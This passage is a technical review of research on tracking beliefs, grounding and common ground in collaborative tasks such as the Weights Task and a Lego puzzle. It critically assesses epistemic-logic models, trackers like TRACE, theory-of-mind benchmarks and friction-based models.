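| Puts the green block on the pan, taking it for the blue one | green is on the pan | blue is on the pan |

The last case is the most worrying for a robot at the table. The robot correctly sees that the green block is on the pan and concludes that she believes so too, so it has no reason to warn her. She then writes down the wrong weight for the blue block. People usually know what they are trying to do but can be wrong about what they have done. Pustejovsky and Zhu's account of agents is even stronger than the rule, because it holds that agents know their own actions.

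Guesses are easier to accommodate. Pustejovsky and Zhu's general description of speech acts allows a statement to carry some other "appropriate" attitude in place of belief, so a designer could mark "maybe thirty" as a guess. But their final rule has no exceptions, and people sometimes guess without saying "maybe".

Even a sincere statement by someone who knows the facts can break the rule. *A Model of Information State in Situated Multimodal Dialogue* (Lai, Donatelli and colleagues, 2025) analyses a building task in which one person tells another how to arrange some blocks. The instructor says "there's a block" about a spot on the table where no block stands yet. He is describing the finished structure and expects his partner to put one there. If a program inferred that he believed a block was already there, it might correct him instead of helping.

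### Recording only what someone has expressed

A more cautious program would record that the human has publicly expressed a belief and leave open whether she holds it. Gaudou, Herzig and Longin build a logic on this idea in *Grounding and the expression of belief* (2006). Their formula G_K φ means that φ is publicly established in the group K. If K has only one member, it means that this member believes φ.

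If agent i tells the group φ, the immediate result is G_K G_i φ, which means it is publicly established that i believes φ. This holds even if i is lying and everyone privately suspects it. For a plain fact such as "the scale balances", G_K φ holds exactly when G_K G_i φ holds for every member i. So if Participant 3 says that the scale balances and Participant 1 agrees, the group has not yet established that it balances, because Participant 2 has not expressed anything.

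Gaudou and colleagues illustrate the logic with three agents, A, B and C. Agent A privately thinks that C is smart but tells B that C is not, and B agrees. C then joins them, A says that C is smart, and both B and C agree. The pair A and B has established that C is not smart, and the trio has established that C is smart, while A has believed throughout that C is smart. If what each group established were modelled as common belief, A's beliefs would be contradictory. In their logic the three facts are consistent, because what a group has established can differ from what its members or subgroups believe.

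The logic assumes that all attending agents perceive each speech act perfectly, so a robot would still have to decide whether the participant at the laptop was attending. It also doesn't easily accommodate people who change their minds. An agent may inform a group of φ only if the group has not already established that the agent doesn't believe φ. Once the human has said that the scale is level, the group has established that she doesn't believe it tips, so she can't then inform them that it does. She would first need some way to withdraw her statement, and Gaudou and colleagues leave belief revision to later work. A follow-up, Gaudou, Herzig and colleagues' *On Modal Logics of Group Belief*, adds public announcements to a logic of group belief.

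To predict what a human will do next, a robot needs to estimate what she believes as well as track what she has expressed. Asher and Lascarides, in *Commitments, Beliefs and Intentions in Dialogue*, connect the two with a default rule. Someone who publicly commits to φ *normally* believes φ, so the listener infers this belief unless it leads to a contradiction. Commitments themselves may contradict each other, because Asher and Lascarides drop principle D for them.

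This makes some lies detectable. In the story of the three agents, the second has heard the first commit to both "smart" and "not smart". The default can't apply to both, so the second agent realises that the first is being insincere, but can't tell which statement to believe. The third has heard only the compliment and takes it as sincere. Asher and Lascarides contrast this with a man who says that it is raining, hears "No it's not", and replies, "Oh, you're right." He also contradicts his earlier statement, but he has dropped that commitment, so nobody should call him a liar.

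The default suits the weighing task better than a strict rule does. The robot can assume that the human believes what she says until her statements or actions conflict. Like most people, it will still miss a single lie that fits with everything else she says and does.

### Understanding before agreement

A slip of the tongue needs a different remedy, because the speaker is sincere. If the human says "blue" but means green, the robot's best chance of catching the error is to treat her words as provisional until the two have checked them. Clark and Brennan call this process grounding, whereas Gaudou and colleagues, like Asher and Lascarides, use the word for public agreement that something is true.

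Clark and Brennan's two phases, presentation and acceptance, are difficult for a program to apply while people are still talking. One utterance can both accept the previous contribution and present a new one. *A Computational Theory of Grounding in Natural Language Conversation* (Traum, 1994) instead labels utterances by the *grounding acts* they perform on a unit of content. One person initiates the unit and may continue it, and it is complete when their partner acknowledges it. Kruijff-Korbayová (2004), in *Computational Model of Grounding*, draws this as a network with starting, pending and final states. Initiating a unit moves it to the pending state, continuing keeps it there, and acknowledging moves it to the final state.

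Other acts handle problems in understanding. In a dialogue from *Conversational Grounding* (2024), two people are comparing pictures. One initiates a unit by saying that she sees only one stone. Her partner requests a repair by asking "Only one?" She makes the repair by answering that it is one big stone, and her partner acknowledges it with "Okay yeah." A program should treat her description as understood only after this acknowledgement.

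If the human says "put the blue one on the left" and corrects herself before the robot responds, the unit is still pending, so nothing needs to be undone. The robot can also ask "the blue one?" when she is looking at the green block. However, the network doesn't represent who believes what. A partner who acknowledges a statement has understood it but may still think it false. Asher and Lascarides suggest that their logic can fill this gap by explaining why a grounding act changes the content of the dialogue in one case and someone's state of mind in another.

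### Actions as proposals

Partners can understand each other's words and still disagree about which objects the words refer to. In the building task, the two people sit in separate rooms with a video link. The signaller has a picture of a block structure, and the actor has the blocks. Lai and colleagues describe their shared information state with six parts:

- the things they have mentioned, and the facts they accept about them
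- the questions under discussion
- a to-do list for the signaller
- a to-do list for the actor
- the environment, which includes the objects and everything anyone has done
- a function g that links the things they have mentioned to objects in the environment

The signaller says, "Take another block; put it next to it," and gestures towards a spot. This adds a block b and a location l to the things mentioned, and puts "take" and "put" on the actor's to-do list. So far g has no value for b or l.

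The actor now places block B2 at location L2, and so *proposes* that g(b) = B2 and g(l) = L2. The proposals join the questions under discussion, and only the signaller can settle them, by saying yes or by moving on to the next instruction. He asks her to spread the blocks apart by less than a block's width. This request accepts her choice of block but rejects the location, so g(b) is now B2 and g(l) is still open. She moves both blocks, and he eventually accepts the new positions.

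This approach handles Diana's mistake more simply than rewinding does. When she picks up the yellow block, she is only proposing that "that" meant yellow. The user rejects the proposal by saying "No, the white one," so no accepted fact has to be removed from the record. The approach also gives the robot a good reason to act slowly and in plain view, so that the human has time to object.

Keeping the rejected proposals helps too. *A Multimodal Framework for Aligning Human Linguistic Descriptions with Visual Perceptual Data* (Bingham, 2026) presents a program for a game in which one player describes abstract figures and the other has to identify them. The program sorts possible names for the figures into settled, pending and rejected. A robot with a list like this would not offer the yellow block again when the user next pointed to the same place.

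Lai and colleagues assume a single, objective, fully public information state. Two people who take "it" to refer to different things have no such state, at least until one of them notices. Treating the human's next instruction as acceptance of the robot's last action makes this problem worse. Suppose the robot puts the wrong block on the pan while the human is writing, and she says, without looking up, "Now add the green one." The shared record would show that she had accepted the robot's choice, although she never saw it. The robot can avoid this error by checking its own record of where she was looking before it treats her instruction as acceptance.

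## Tracking common ground in real conversations

The update rules for the shared record work on formulas that represent people's behaviour, but a robot at the table starts with sound and pictures. It has to work out that a person spoke, that her "that one" meant the blue block, that she was making a claim about its weight, and whether anybody agreed. Khebour and colleagues call this job *common ground tracking*, which means identifying, as a conversation goes on, the task-relevant propositions that all the participants accept as true. An older problem, dialogue state tracking, concerns what a single user wants, as when a booking system keeps up with a customer's changing request.

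### From video to shared facts

Suppose the human points at the purple block and says, "That's more than twenty." A tracker processes this remark in five steps:

1. **Recognise the signals.** Speech recognition produces the words. Vision software finds the blocks, the pointing hand, the direction of each head and anything that someone puts on the scale.
2. **Fill in the references.** The program replaces "that" with the name of the block she is pointing at, a step called dense paraphrasing.
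3. **Extract the proposition.** The result is purple > 20.
4. **Classify the stance.** The remark may be a statement, which offers evidence for the proposition, or it may accept or doubt something that is already under discussion.
5. **Apply closure rules.** These update the stores of questions, evidence and facts. If someone accepts that purple > 20, for example, 10 and 20 grams drop off the list of possible weights.

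An error at any step affects the later ones. If the program mistakes the block she is pointing at for the blue one, it can classify her stance correctly and still record evidence about the wrong block.

### First results from the Weights Task

Khebour and colleagues tested such a pipeline on the ten recorded groups of the Weights Task. The groups produced 1,822 utterances, but annotators found a relevant stance in only 271 of them: 195 statements, 61 acceptances and 15 doubts. The two people who annotated the stances could replay the video, but they still often disagreed about who had stated or accepted what, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.50 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). An expert settled the differences.

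The stance classifier is a neural network that processes an utterance and the three before it. Its inputs are the wording, tone of voice, gestures, actions, and labels for how the group was collaborating. Khebour and colleagues trained it on nine groups and tested it on the tenth, repeating this for each group. People had transcribed the speech and annotated the gestures and actions by hand, so the test did not cover most of the first step.

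The classifier reached a weighted F1 of 0.61. F1 combines the share of a program's labels that are right with the share of true cases it finds, and the weighted version counts common classes more heavily. A program that labelled all 271 utterances as statements would be right 72% of the time and score almost as well, with a weighted F1 of about 0.60. The comparison is rough, because 0.61 is an average over groups with different mixtures of stances, but it suggests that the classifier had learned little about detecting agreement.

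For the whole pipeline, the main measure is the Dice coefficient, which compares the set of propositions the program produces, P, with the set it should have produced, T:

Dice = 2|P ∩ T| / (|P| + |T|)

If the correct facts are red = 10, blue = 10 and green = 20, and the program lists red = 10, blue = 10, purple = 30 and yellow = 50, two propositions match, so the score is 2 × 2 / (4 + 3), or about 0.57. The table gives scores averaged over the ten groups.

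| Store | All signals | Wording only |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Evidence | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| Facts | 0.43 | 0.30 |
| Facts and evidence combined | 0.89 | 0.88 |

The extra signals improve scores only for the store of facts, and the effect varies by group. The score rises from 0 to 0.79 in Group 10 but falls from 0.83 to 0.64 in Group 7. Khebour and colleagues attribute this to differences in how the groups communicate. Group 1 tended to say full propositions aloud, whereas Group 10 said things like "ten and ten" while pointing and moving blocks.

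That is plausible, but the classifier's preference for statements probably matters too. Khebour and colleagues also trained classifiers on one kind of signal at a time. In eight of the ten groups, those trained on tone of voice, collaboration labels, actions or gestures alone all had exactly the same combined score. This would happen if each labelled nearly everything a statement.

In these results the program looked up the propositions in the human annotations instead of extracting them itself. The combined score of 0.89, which ignores whether the program counted a proposition as a fact or only as evidence, therefore does not show that the program can work out what people are talking about. Khebour and colleagues also tried a version that compared the paraphrased wording with a list of possible propositions, but it struggled with remarks about several blocks. For example, when one student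 guessed that green was twenty and that red and blue were ten each, the program answered red = 50, green = 20 and purple = 10.

Khebour and colleagues produced the correct sets by running the same closure rules that the program uses over the human labels. If the rules misrepresent people, for example by assuming that they accept every consequence of what they have accepted, the error appears in both sets and does not lower the program's score. A perfect score would therefore show only that the program had matched the annotators' labels, which may differ from what the students believed.

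### Doing it live

*TRACE* (VanderHoeven, Bhalla and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that runs all five steps while the group is working. It finds pointing gestures in depth video, projects a widening beam from the finger and checks which blocks fall inside it. It has no eye tracker, so it estimates gaze from the direction of the nose. It treats gaze only as a secondary clue because people are always facing something. The stance classifier uses wording and tone of voice.

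TRACE also moves a proposition from the facts back to the evidence when someone expresses doubt about it. If someone says only "yeah" or "I don't think so", the system applies the remark to the most recently stated proposition. This will sometimes be the wrong proposition when three people are talking at once.

The blocks allow 5,005 possible propositions, but students expressed only 128 of them in the recordings, since they had no need to state propositions such as "yellow, purple and green together outweigh red". To make up for the shortage of examples, VanderHoeven and colleagues had GPT-4 write ten sentences for each of the 128, and trained the extraction model on both these and the real transcripts.

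TRACE was tested on four groups. Its score for facts was zero in three of them and 0.205 in the fourth. The next table gives the combined scores for facts and evidence. It also shows how these scores change when human annotations replace the output of one component, which indicates how much that component's errors lower them.

| Version | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 4 | Group 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
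| Fully automatic | 0.246 | 0.377 | 0.231 | 0.464 | 0.330 |
| Human transcripts | 0.383 | 0.324 | 0.419 | 0.555 | 0.420 |
| Human pointing labels | 0.384 | 0.377 | 0.368 | 0.608 | 0.434 |
| Human block locations | 0.220 | 0.405 | 0.255 | 0.508 | 0.347 |
| Khebour and colleagues, wording only | 1.000 | 0.922 | 0.832 | 0.959 | 0.928 |

VanderHoeven and colleagues think improving speech recognition is most promising, since mistaking "that" for "the" is enough to lose a reference. But on these averages, better detection of pointing would help slightly more. In one scene, the system misses a student's right hand pointing at the green block and wrongly detects pointing in the left hand. The object detector often confuses the blue and purple blocks, but correcting this changes the average very little.

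None of the three replacements closes much of the gap to the earlier results, so much of the remaining error must come from the later steps or from errors in several components at once. TRACE's task is also harder, because it has to identify which utterances express a stance, while Khebour and colleagues' program received only those that did.

An error in one step can prevent TRACE from using correct results from the others. In a demonstration video, a student says, "okay, I guess this one's 10". TRACE correctly works out that "this one" is the red block and extracts red = 10, but it misclassifies the remark as an acceptance. An acceptance can only promote a proposition that is already in the store of evidence, and red = 10 is not there yet, so the system does not record it as a fact.

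Missing facts in a robot's record of common ground are probably less harmful than invented ones. A robot that records too little will ask about things the group has already settled, which is annoying. If it wrongly records an acceptance, it may rely on a weight that one person has only suggested.

### Three directors and a builder

Zhu and colleagues designed the Distributed Partial Information Puzzle to give participants different information at the start, unlike the Weights Task. Four people sit around a table. Three of them, the directors, each have a tablet showing one side of a 3×3×3 structure of large Lego blocks, but they are not told which side it is. The fourth, the builder, has no picture but is the only one allowed to touch the blocks. The group finishes when all three directors agree that the structure matches their pictures.

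No single person can solve the puzzle. *Flout at Your Own Risk* (VanderHoeven, Nath and Krishnaswamy, 2026) analyses an exchange in which Director 1 asks for a long block and confirms that it is yellow. The builder then asks about the colour of another block, and Director 3 answers that the bottom one is green. The builder removes a red block to reach the one beneath it. This action depends on what both directors have said, and neither could have given the whole instruction.

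Zhu and colleagues recorded 33 groups and annotated ten. Nine of these succeeded, taking about seven minutes on average. The other, Group 7, took almost 54 minutes and built a structure that did not match the three views, so Zhu and colleagues analysed it separately.

Pairs of annotators agreed closely on the propositions people expressed in speech (kappa 0.97), the position of the blocks (0.89) and whether each person accepted, doubted or denied a relation between blocks (0.81). Gestures were harder to agree on. On a different scale from 0 to 1, agreement was 0.50 for all the gestures that either annotator noticed but 0.85 for those that both noticed, so the annotators mostly agreed about what a gesture meant once both had seen it.

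Following the lexical event models, the logical tracker assumes that people believe what they see, do and say. It keeps a list of who currently accepts each relation, such as "the green block is on the red one". When at least two people accept a relation, the tracker labels it as their common ground. If someone doubts the relation, the tracker temporarily removes them from the list, and if someone denies it, the tracker deletes the shared belief.

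Zhu and colleagues compared this tracker with three set-ups using language models: Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3-4B, and GPT-5-mini, with GPT-5 taking over where GPT-5-mini left out part of its answer. All of them worked from the annotations, not from video. There were four experiments:

- The language models received only the builder's actions and had to give the state of the structure.
- They received the annotations of speech, gesture and action, and had to do the same.
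- The logical tracker computed the group's common ground from all the annotations, and Zhu and colleagues compared these beliefs with the structure.
- The language models received all the annotations and had to give the group's common ground, which Zhu and colleagues compared with the tracker's answer.

Each cell below gives two Dice scores, averaged over the nine successful groups. The first measures agreement turn by turn, and the second measures agreement at the end of the conversation.

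| Experiment | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-4B | GPT-5-mini/GPT-5 | Logical tracker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structure from actions | 0.219 / 0.049 | 0.276 / 0.107 | 0.382 / 0.159 | not tested |
| Structure from all annotations | 0.118 / 0.471 | 0.139 / 0.668 | 0.029 / 0.250 | 0.062 / 0.369 |
| The tracker's common ground | 0.140 / 0.221 | 0.115 / 0.138 | 0.288 / 0.363 | the standard of comparison |

Zhu and colleagues emphasise that the tracker did better than GPT-5-mini/GPT-5 at predicting the structure from all the annotations, but with nine groups the difference was not statistically significant (p ≈ 0.2). The tracker also did worse than both small open models, by a wide margin against Qwen3-4B. These results don't support a general claim that either logic or language models are better at this task.

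The scores for actions alone are surprisingly low, with the best model reaching only 0.159. The annotators derived the list of actions from their record of the structure, so a program that followed the list should recover most of the final state. The models seem to have lost track of blocks over a long sequence, so these scores are weak evidence of how well they reason about belief.

When the models also received the other annotations, their turn-by-turn scores fell and their final scores rose. Zhu and colleagues suggest that speech and gesture add noise until there is enough context, and help after that. Some of the improvement in the final scores may also come from an easier answer format. The models had to draw each director's view as a grid in the first experiment, but listed relations between blocks directly in the second.

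The strangest result came from Group 7, where Qwen3-4B and GPT-5-mini/GPT-5 matched the tracker's common ground perfectly, scoring 1.000 on both measures. Zhu and colleagues explain that the group was too confused to share much, so the models correctly returned small or empty sets. But the tracker's set cannot have been empty at the end, because its beliefs scored 0.226 against the final structure. Matching a tiny set perfectly is also much easier than matching a large one well.

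### Blocks and beliefs

Zhu and colleagues treat the state of the board as an observable record of what the group has agreed. This is convenient because anyone can check where a block is, but a block can be on the board without everyone believing it belongs there, and the group can share beliefs that the board doesn't show.

Suppose the directors have all agreed that a yellow block goes in the corner, but the builder has not yet picked it up. A tracker that correctly lists this agreement loses marks because the block is not on the board. If the builder instead places a block on Director 1's instruction while the other two directors are studying their tablets, the block is on the board but the directors have not agreed to anything. In both cases, a program that ignored the people and only recorded the positions of the blocks would get a perfect score.

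The last experiment does not rely on the board, but it measures only how far the models agree with the tracker, and either could be wrong when they disagree. To find out which, researchers would need to stop the group occasionally and ask each person privately what they believed and what they thought the others believed. This would interrupt the conversation, but even a few such checks would give both kinds of program a better target.

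The label is also a problem. If Directors 1 and 2 both accept φ, the tracker has established at most B₁φ ∧ B₂φ, which is shared belief rather than common belief, because the tracker never checks what either director believes about the other.

This gap can easily arise in the puzzle. Two directors' views can overlap at a corner, so both may know from their own tablets that the block there is red. Suppose Director 1 tells the builder this while Director 2 is distracted by her tablet. A minute later, Director 2 nods when the builder points to the same block, but Director 1 is looking elsewhere. The tracker labels the relation as their common ground because both have accepted it, but neither knows that the other agrees. A robot relying on that label would see no reason to tell either director that the other agrees.

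In practice the label will often be right, because four people at one table usually hear each other, but that depends on where they sit and what they notice, which the tracker does not check. The tracker could record who was in a position to see or hear each acceptance, and apply the label only when everyone in the set was. It would also help to distinguish propositions that two of the four accept from those that all four accept, because Khebour and colleagues' definition of common ground requires everyone to accept a proposition, while the rule for the puzzle requires only two.

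### Questions with exact answers

Researchers have to estimate which statements about belief are true in a real conversation. They can compute this for an invented story, because the writer specifies who sees what and a program builds a Kripke model that determines the answers.

Sileo and Lernould (2023) used this method in *MindGames* to test early language models. They generated short problems about people with muddy foreheads, people who may be thirsty, and people who have drawn cards, each with a series of public announcements. The model checker SMCDEL then worked out whether a conclusion such as "Alice can know whether Bob is muddy" followed.

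Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and the GPT-3 models did not consistently beat chance. On a sample of 20 problems, GPT-3.5 got 60% right and GPT-4 got 70%. Two language researchers averaged 94% on a larger sample, and most of their errors came from confusing "know whether" with "know that".

In one problem that GPT-4 got wrong, two people are in a room with a mirror, and someone announces publicly that not everyone's forehead is muddy. GPT-4 answered that Robert could not know whether everyone's forehead was muddy, even though he had just heard that not everyone's was. Sileo and Lernould also point out that a logic solver gets every problem right, though few people would credit it with understanding minds. Success on such questions shows that a system can compute what follows from a description, but a robot also has to produce the description.

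Logic can check the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning as well as its final answer. In *DEL-ToM*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2025) generated 20,000 stories in which people move objects, leave rooms and tell each other things. A simulator based on dynamic epistemic logic computed the relevant belief after each sentence, and GPT-4o-mini wrote step-by-step solutions to the same stories. Wu and colleagues used the simulator's results to identify the wrong steps, then trained a second model, the verifier, to recognise such errors.

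A small language model can then write up to 1,024 solutions to a new story, and the verifier's scores determine which answer to give. The table shows the percentage of correct answers by order of belief, where order 0 questions are only about where the object is.

| Order of belief | Qwen3-4B alone | Qwen3-4B with verifier | Llama-3.2-3B alone | Llama-3.2-3B with verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 68.2 | 85.0 |
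| 1 | 79.8 | 85.0 | 52.0 | 80.0 |
| 2 | 79.3 | 90.0 | 43.2 | 82.5 |
| 3 | 70.2 | 82.5 | 37.0 | 82.5 |
| 4 | 46.0 | 65.0 | 36.8 | 75.0 |

Taking the most common answer among the many solutions did not help, so the improvement comes from the verifier and not just from more attempts. The figures may be somewhat inflated, because Wu and colleagues report the best of four ways of combining the verifier's scores. Most models also gained less on stories written by people. On those stories, Qwen3-4B rose from 84.4% to 89.4%, and the smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, got slightly worse at false beliefs.

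Some of the stories' rules differ from those of epistemic logic. In the prompt's worked example, a public claim changes only first- and second-order beliefs, whereas in the logic a public announcement changes beliefs at every order. A model could therefore learn to do well on these stories and still be wrong about public announcements, the most basic event in the logic.

### When agents see different things

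More recent models do very well on the classic puzzles, but not always by working out who knows what. *Beyond Memorization* (Gabay, Stanovsky and Peterfreund, 2026) tested this with variations on the muddy children puzzle. Each of ten children can see every forehead but their own. If k children are muddy and their father announces that at least q are, the muddy children work out that they are muddy in round k − q + 1. A model can therefore answer by applying this formula, without reasoning about possible worlds.

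Gabay and colleagues first changed the story, for example by replacing the children with gymnasts waiting to hear who had reached a final. They then changed the logic by letting each agent see only a random selection of the others. No simple formula covers this asymmetric case. Their solver starts with every world that fits the announcement. In each round, it works out who would know their own status in each remaining world, then deletes the worlds that don't match what the agents have said. The scores below are F1 scores averaged over "yes" and "no" answers, where 1 is perfect.

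| Model | Classic story, same view | Classic story, different views | New story, same view | New story, different views |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B-thinking | 1.00 | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.61 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| GPT-5 | 1.00 | 0.34 | 1.00 | 0.56 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.99 | 0.28 | 0.94 | 0.08 |

Changing the story made little difference as long as everyone had the same kind of view, but changing who could see whom made a large difference. For a robot, this is the more worrying failure because people in a room nearly always see different things. For example, the human can see the scale and the robot cannot, or one student is looking at a laptop.

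Scores dropped partly because the problem is harder. Models could also answer "I don't know", which was never correct in these tests, so a cautious model could score close to zero. The prompt also asks for the answer before the explanation, and only the first line counts, which puts a model that does not reason before writing at a disadvantage. This may explain why Claude Opus 4.6 got only 46% on the standard muddy children puzzle, about what guessing would give.

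Developers have released stronger models since these tests, so the scores do not show how well a current model would do. The solver gets the asymmetric puzzles right by construction. A sensible design might have a language model translate the scene into a representation of who sees what and leave the updating to the solver. This design would still depend on a correct translation, and TRACE loses most of its accuracy at that step on real conversations.

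### Using what one has tracked

*EnactToM* (2026) points out that most tests of this kind ask a model to report beliefs, and that some models report them correctly but fail to act on them. *Frame of Reference* (2026) similarly cautions that a language model's fluent acknowledgement of a remark may be an "illusion of grounding" if the model cannot use the information later, when the conversation has become too long for it to process at once. A social robot that meets the same person every week would soon reach that limit.

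*CRAFT* (Nath, VanderHoeven and Krishnaswamy, 2026) uses the Lego puzzle to test how language models act, in a text-only simulation where they play the directors and the builder. Nath and colleagues tried 15 models as directors, 8 with open weights and 7 from leading developers. Each director first reasons privately about its view and then writes a public message, so the researchers can tell whether it misread the view or described it badly. The builder chooses from a list of moves that the simulator has already checked against the goal, so that the builder's mistakes don't obscure those of the directors.

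Models with stronger reasoning did not reliably coordinate better, and groups whose members wrote better messages did not always build more of the structure. Nath and colleagues explain that a director can describe its own wall perfectly and still be unhelpful if another director has just said the same thing or the builder needs something else first. To choose a useful message, a director has to keep track of what the others already know.

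In *Flout at Your Own Risk*, VanderHoeven and colleagues used the same simulation to separate the difficulty of building from that of communicating. Some boards started partly built. A single builder that could see all three views finished with 92.2% of the blocks in place running on GPT-4.1-mini and 93.4% on GPT-5.4-mini. When directors had to give the instructions, the figures fell to 39.9% and 45.9%, even though every agent could still see all three views.

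VanderHoeven and colleagues attribute the drop to noisy communication. This probably explains much of it, since everyone in these games had full information about the goal. But the lone builder also received three correct moves to choose from at every step, while the builder in the group had to interpret the directors' messages with a tool that estimated how much each would help. Giving both builders the same list of moves would show how much of the drop is due to communication.

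## Disagreement and resistance to new information

Suppose the human is sure that the purple block weighs 30 grams, the robot is sure that it weighs 40, and each says so. If both remarks count as public announcements, no possible worlds remain. Ranking worlds by plausibility avoids this, but then both parties believe whoever speaks last. Each remark moves the worlds where it is true to the top of both rankings, so if the robot speaks second, both parties end up believing that the block weighs 40 grams.

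These rules describe a listener who always accepts new information. But people who disagree ask for reasons, repeat themselves or weigh the block again. Obiso and colleagues call a listener's resistance to new information *epistemic friction*. This resistance can be useful because someone who resists a claim may look at it more carefully.

### Friction as a share of worlds

Let B_a be the set of worlds that agent a considers possible, and E the set of worlds that fit the evidence for a claim φ. Obiso and colleagues define alignment as the share of a's worlds that fit both the claim and the evidence:

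alignment = (number of worlds in B_a that are in E and make φ true) / (number of worlds in B_a)

Friction is proportional to 1 − alignment. The examples below treat the two as equal.

One participant was looking at a laptop and missed the weighing in which green balanced red and blue. The weighings he did see settle blue's weight but leave four possibilities for green, with purple always 10 grams heavier than green. Yellow could have any of its five weights, so he is left with 4 × 5 = 20 worlds. Participant 1's claim that purple weighs 30 grams is true only in the five worlds where green weighs 20 grams. Without any evidence, alignment is 5/20 = 0.25 and friction is 0.75.

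If Participant 1 then explains that green balanced red and blue, this evidence fits the same five worlds, so alignment is still 5/20. Obiso and colleagues expect more evidence to raise alignment, but in this formula it can only remove worlds from the numerator, so it never lowers friction. Dividing by the number of his worlds that fit the evidence would solve the problem. Alignment would then be 5/5 and friction zero, as it should be for someone who trusts the report.

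The formula also gives a high friction score when people are uninformed rather than resistant. Before anyone knows any weights, red weighs 10 grams in a fifth of the worlds, so telling the group that red weighs 10 grams produces friction of 0.8, although nobody objects. The score would not be much higher, at 1, for someone convinced that red weighs 20 grams.

The same paper also describes friction differently, as occurring when an agent cannot reach the new beliefs just by narrowing down the old ones. That separates these cases better, because the group only has to narrow down its worlds, while the person convinced of 20 grams has to bring back worlds he had ruled out.

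For a whole group, Obiso and colleagues propose finding the claim with the highest average friction, adding evidence for it or rewording it, and updating everyone's beliefs. This process repeats until the average friction across all claims and people is low enough. A robot should also check the highest individual value, because the average can be low even when one person strongly disagrees. For example, if three people discuss ten claims and the only friction is one person's complete rejection of one claim, the average is only 1/30.

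### Beliefs as lists of numbers

To apply the idea to recorded conversations, Obiso and colleagues replace sets of worlds with vectors of five numbers, one each for the red, blue, green, purple and yellow blocks, in that order. The assertion that red and blue both weigh 10 grams becomes a = [10, 10, 0, 0, 0], where a zero means the speaker has given no information about that block. Someone then asks about the blue block, "What if it's not 10 grams?", and this question becomes b = [0, −10, 0, 0, 0].

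Alignment is now the cosine of the angle between the vectors. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. The first speaker's new belief vector is:

a′ = a + m × cos(a, b) × b

Two settings, α and β, determine m. If the cosine is positive, m is the smaller of α and β. If it is negative, m is −α. With both settings at 1, the calculation is:

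1. The products of matching entries add up to −100. The vectors have lengths √200 ≈ 14.14 and 10, so the cosine is −100/141.4 ≈ −0.707.
2. The cosine is negative, so m = −1 and m × cos(a, b) ≈ 0.707.
3. Multiplying b by 0.707 gives [0, −7.07, 0, 0, 0].
4. Adding this to a gives [10, 2.93, 0, 0, 0].

The 2.93 is not a weight in grams. It means that the speaker is now less committed to the claim that blue weighs 10.

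The two minus signs cancel, so the listener always moves towards the other speaker, and furthest when the two disagree most, which is persuasion and almost the opposite of resistance. With the values Obiso and colleagues use in their experiment, α = 5 and β = 2, the same tentative question takes the blue entry from 10 to −25.4, turning a firm belief into a strong denial. In the formula, a listener with very low settings ignores everyone, although Obiso and colleagues describe this as a frictionless case in which listeners naively adopt whatever others say.

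### Four groups from the Weights Task

Obiso and colleagues tested the vector model on four groups, using annotations of what the participants had asserted. They followed only the quietest person in each group. If that person stated or accepted a block's weight, the program entered the weight directly. It used the formula for everyone else's statements. A regression fitted to three groups then predicted the weights for the fourth from its final vector or last few vectors. The table shows the average error in grams (root mean squared error) over 100 runs.

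| Vectors used | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 4 | Group 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| last one | 2.6 | 2.9 | 7.7 | 2.2 |
| last two | 1.9 | 2.6 | 10.7 | 2.0 |
| last three | 4.4 | 2.9 | 13.3 | 2.4 |
| last four | 5.2 | 2.4 | 17.5 | 3.1 |

Group 4's conversation was shorter and had fewer updates. The yellow block usually caused the most error, probably because groups weigh it last and talk about it least.

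Every group found the same weights, so the right answer was identical in the training and test groups. A program that always output 10, 10, 20, 30 and 50 grams, without using the conversation, would have had no error. Obiso and colleagues also chose α and β by their results on these four groups, and did not compare the model with any other method. The model's errors of two or three grams therefore give little reason to think that the vectors track anyone's beliefs.

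### What the vectors leave out

The vectors don't capture even the disagreement between the human and the robot. "Purple weighs 30" is [0, 0, 0, 30, 0] and "purple weighs 40" is [0, 0, 0, 40, 0]. These point in the same direction, so alignment is 1 and friction is 0. If the claims are represented as sets of worlds instead, no world fits both, so friction is 1.

The encoding uses −20 for "green does not weigh 20" and 0 for silence about green, to distinguish denying a claim from having no view, but this distinction fails during updates. The vectors [10, 0, 0, 0, 0] and [0, 0, 20, 0, 0] are at right angles, so someone who knows only red's weight learns nothing from hearing that green weighs 20. To avoid this, the experiment starts the other four entries at random values between 0 and 10, which gives people weak beliefs about blocks they know nothing about. A doubt can also bring an entry close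 to zero, so that someone who is torn looks like someone who has never considered the question.

The vector also doesn't capture logical consequence. If red weighs 10 grams, green weighs 20 and purple balances the two together, purple weighs 30 in every remaining world, but the purple entry in the vector doesn't change until somebody mentions purple. All five entries are about blocks, so none can represent what the human thinks the robot believes.

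### Training a model to make people reconsider

Once a robot has found a disagreement, it has to decide what to say about it. Nath, Graff and colleagues (2025) train a language model to do this in *Frictional Agent Alignment Framework*. A *frictive state* arises when one person believes a claim relevant to the task and another sees evidence against it. The state is *functionally frictive* if it holds up the task or puts it at serious risk. The model responds with a *friction intervention*, which prompts people to re-examine their beliefs and need not take either side. An example is "Did everyone see the green block being weighed?"

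Such remarks are rare in real conversations. The Weights Task has about four per group, and DeliData, a collection of 500 group discussions of a card puzzle, has about three and a half. In the puzzle, players see four cards, such as D, A, 4 and 7, and decide which to turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel has an even number on the other side. The answer is A and 7, but many people choose 4.

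To get more examples, Nath and colleagues had GPT-4o describe frictive states, write possible interventions and score them. This produced 68,618 pairs of better and worse interventions for the card puzzle and 56,698 for simulated versions of the Weights Task. They then trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to minimise the average of:

(1 − β(ΔR + ΔR′))²

ΔR measures how much more strongly the new model favours the better intervention, compared with the original model, when both are given the conversation and a description of the frictive state. ΔR′ is the same measure without the description. The loss is zero when ΔR + ΔR′ = 1/β, where β is a constant unrelated to the one in the vector formula. Training therefore aims for a fixed margin between the two interventions.

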